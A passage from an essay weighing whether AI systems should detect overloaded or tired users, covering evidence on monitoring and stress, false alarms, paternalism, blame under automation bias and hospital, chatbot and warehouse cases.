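| Stress, monitoring with feedback | 4 | 0.27 | 0.21 to 0.33 |
| Stress, monitoring without feedback | 11 | −0.02 | −0.15 to 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |

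The overall correlation between monitoring and stress is small. If an employer monitored half of its workers and stress followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time. Using the workplace correlation, the figure would be about 59%. Siegel and colleagues argue that even small effects could matter for people who are monitored for hours a day over many years.

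It is less clear that monitoring causes the stress. Employers choose whom to monitor, and much of the workplace research took place in call centres, where the work may be stressful for other reasons. Laboratory studies can avoid this problem, and they found no relationship between monitoring and stress. But they are short and nobody's job depends on them. In one, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, which can't show what years of monitoring do to someone.

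The feedback result looks worrying for a system that warns its users, because a warning is a form of feedback. But the difference may reflect the setting more than the feedback, since all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories and three of the four with feedback came from workplaces.

Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was transparent and less invasive, but that monitoring was associated with more stress whatever its characteristics. However, Deng, Lu and colleagues, in *The power of precision*, found that algorithmic monitoring could make employees think their organisation was fairer.

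Most employers monitor people to protect productivity and company interests, so these results may not apply to a private warning meant to help the worker. Siegel and colleagues found too few studies of monitoring for employees' own development to say whether it is less stressful. Defenders of detection can reasonably suggest that a private warning would be less stressful, but they have little evidence for it. They also can't assume that monitoring improves performance enough to make up for any stress, since the overall correlation between the two was almost exactly zero.

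### Who gets the false alarms?

People who use a screen reader, have a tremor or write in a second language may type in ways that a detector mistakes for overload. Suppose a detector gives false alarms on 10% of normal shifts for most staff, but on 40% for the 5% of staff with unusual typing patterns. The overall rate would be 11.5%, which is so close to the rate for most staff that it would hardly reveal the problem.

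Comparing each person with her own past behaviour would reduce these errors, but it would work badly for someone whose condition changes from day to day. The supplier should at least test the detector separately on the groups it is most likely to misjudge. The consequences of an alarm also matter, because six extra warnings that are a nuisance in private could lose someone a promotion if they appeared in a manager's report.

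Correct alarms can also be unfair. A worker with a sleep disorder or a sick child may be more tired than her colleagues, so even a perfect detector would flag her more often. If she checks advice as carefully as they do, an employer who acts on those flags would penalise her for tiredness that has done no harm. It is realistic that a tired worker could be this careful, since Reichenbach's students checked more when they were sleepy than they did during the day.

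### Protecting people from their own choices

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for her own good, so slowing a pharmacist down to protect a patient isn't paternalistic. The charge of paternalism applies better to a chatbot that makes an adult wait before accepting its advice about her own holiday. She may know that she hasn't checked the train times and not care, and skipping a check can be sensible when little is at stake.

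A defender might reply that a pause can support a person's autonomy. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue that following a system despite paying attention to contrary evidence can compromise autonomous agency. Someone who follows a recommendation she thinks is wrong may be acting on contradictory beliefs. Excessive trust can also weaken her sense that she has the authority to decide. They propose design tools that make people reflect before accepting advice.

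Jovchevski and colleagues accept, however, that deferring to a system can be rational, for instance when it is much better than people at a task whose results they can't verify. Their argument also applies to rested users, so it supports adding friction for everyone more than it supports detecting who is tired.

Users could choose protections in advance. A user might ask for a delay before any payment the chatbot proposes after 11 p.m., then want to cancel the delay at midnight. The provider would have to decide which of her choices to follow. If only her own money is at stake, the provider can probably justify no more than a delay she can override, especially if the detector is often wrong.

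### Does overload excuse a failure to check?

A fatigue log could help an employer blame a worker for a mistake that its own staffing made likely. Suppose the log shows that a pharmacist received six warnings before she approved a fatal dose. The hospital could argue that it warned her and she carried on. She could reply that 40 patients were waiting and nobody was available to take over. The log also supports her, because it shows that the hospital had six chances to send help. But if the hospital controls the log, it may be able to present the warnings without mentioning the waiting patients. A fair record would include the pharmacist's workload and whether she could get relief, and she would have access to that record.

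Whether someone deserves blame for following wrong automated advice depends partly on how the error happened. Jovchevski and colleagues describe automation bias as "weak" when a person follows advice without consulting accessible evidence against it, and "strong" when the person has attended to that evidence and follows the advice anyway. They associate weak bias with negligence and strong bias with excessive deference to the system.

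In both cases, the evidence must have been accessible, meaning that someone with her expertise could have recognised the conflict with effort. If workload or poor design made checking unreasonably difficult, the evidence was not accessible and the error is not automation bias. Most of the experiments use a broader definition, under which even a severely overworked person can show automation bias.

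The paper applies this reasoning to reports that Israeli military analysts spent only seconds approving some of the targets proposed by an AI system called Lavender. To the extent that the analysts lacked time to verify the targets, Jovchevski and colleagues attribute the resulting wrongful killings to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not to automation bias.

Overload can excuse a failure to check, but only if the workload made it unreasonable to expect one. A pharmacist with 90 seconds for each prescription may have no time to look up every interaction, but she could still question a child's dose that looked ten times too large. She also has less of an excuse if she caused the overload, say by volunteering for an extra shift she knew she couldn't manage. Her fault would then lie mainly in the earlier decision, like that of a driver who sets off knowing he is drowsy.

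Even when a worker has an excuse, others may still be responsible. If her employer set the workload and knew that it left no time for checks, the employer should take most of the blame. Employers and regulators can also discourage people from disagreeing with a system. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on doctors who risk being flagged as "overprescribers", and even losing their licences, if they depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that guides prescribing.

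Some errors fit neither kind of bias. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, four students opened all the evidence without taking it in. They had neither skipped the check nor knowingly preferred the aid's judgement to the evidence. An investigator who saw only their click log might conclude that they had ignored a clear warning.

### Detecting overload and doing nothing

Detection gives a provider evidence that a particular person is overloaded at a particular moment, when before it knew only that some of its users would be. If it then keeps sending her requests, it can't claim to be uninvolved, because it is adding to her workload.

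How much a system should do when it detects overload depends on the quality of the evidence and how disruptive the response is. In the earlier example, a response that completely removed the effect of overload would prevent 8 errors in 260 alarms, or about 0.031 per alarm. If an error does as much harm as losing 100 minutes, each alarm justifies a response about as disruptive as losing 3 minutes. Postponing routine messages would probably be less disruptive than that, but calling in a second pharmacist would be more so. If an error does ten times as much harm, the limit rises to about 31 minutes and the second pharmacist becomes easier to justify.

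A provider that has no useful response still shouldn't mislead anyone. If it has good reason to believe the pharmacist can't review the doses, it should not present her approvals as proof that she did, or train its software on them as if they were careful judgements. It should also tell the hospital when staffing leaves too little time for review, which it can often do without identifying anyone.

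If companies had a duty to respond to the overload they detect, they could be tempted not to look for it. Ignorance is a poor defence when a company has a record of sending one person 300 requests in a shift. That defence would be weakest if the company had already inferred that people were overwhelmed in order to sell them something. But a company could avoid negligence by sending fewer requests, without monitoring everyone's heart rate.

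### A hospital, a chatbot and a warehouse

The four premises of the case for detection look different in a hospital's alert system, a consumer chatbot and a warehouse manager's dashboard.

| | Hospital alert system | Consumer chatbot | Warehouse dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who an error mainly harms | The patient | Usually the user | The worker, colleagues or the employer |
| 1. Overload or fatigue raises wrong-advice acceptance | Good evidence for missed failures, mixed for wrong recommendations | Mixed evidence | Mostly irrelevant, because workers receive instructions they have little room to reject |
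| 2. The system can infer the state | It can count orders and alerts, but typing is ambiguous | It has only messages and timing, and may not know the user | It has plenty of scanning data, but the stock and layout also affect speed |
| 3. Acting on the inference reduces errors | Possibly, if someone can take over some of the work | Friction may help, but detection may add little | Only if the manager reduces the work or moves the worker |
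| 4. The benefit outweighs the costs, and nothing less intrusive does as well | Possible for high-risk decisions, after trying fewer alerts and more staff | Possible if the warning is private and optional | Hard to show, because the employer could lower its targets first |

The hospital has the best moral reason to act, because patients can't protect themselves and paternalism is hardly an issue. The evidence for acting is weaker. Clinicians dismiss most drug alerts, so they don't usually accept too many. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, the medical students who missed errors had a lower mental load than those who caught them. The hospital could start by counting orders and alerts, which would reveal much less about its staff than monitoring their typing or heart rates would.

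Chatbot users can usually turn a warning off or leave, so refusing is less of a problem for them. But when the question is about a child's medicine, someone else is at risk. Exploitation is the greater danger because the company may profit from the same reading of the user's state that triggers the warning. Detecting hurried users also might not prevent many errors, since a time limit hardly changed how often people followed wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's second experiment.

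The objections about refusal, stress and blame are strongest in the warehouse. *The Electronic Supervisor*, a 1980s report described in *The connected workplace*, found early signs that computer monitoring put most pressure on people who lacked training or job security, or whose pay depended on their scores. The Finnish Institute of Occupational Health's *Algorithmic management is becoming more common in the Nordics* (2025) described a consistent link between stress or burnout and algorithmic management, in which software does some of a manager's work. Bowdler reports a survey of 27,250 EU workers in which each one-point increase in the intensity of algorithmic management was associated with a 21% rise in psychosocial risks. This association does not prove causation, since employers may use more of this software in jobs that are already stressful.

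A warehouse has a stronger case for detecting fatigue when a forklift driver might fall asleep. As with drowsiness warnings in cars, though, the safety argument supports a private alarm in the cab more readily than a report to the manager. A dashboard that shows which workers are tired also gives the manager automated advice. If it wrongly labels a worker as tired, a manager who supervises 60 people may accept the label without speaking to her.
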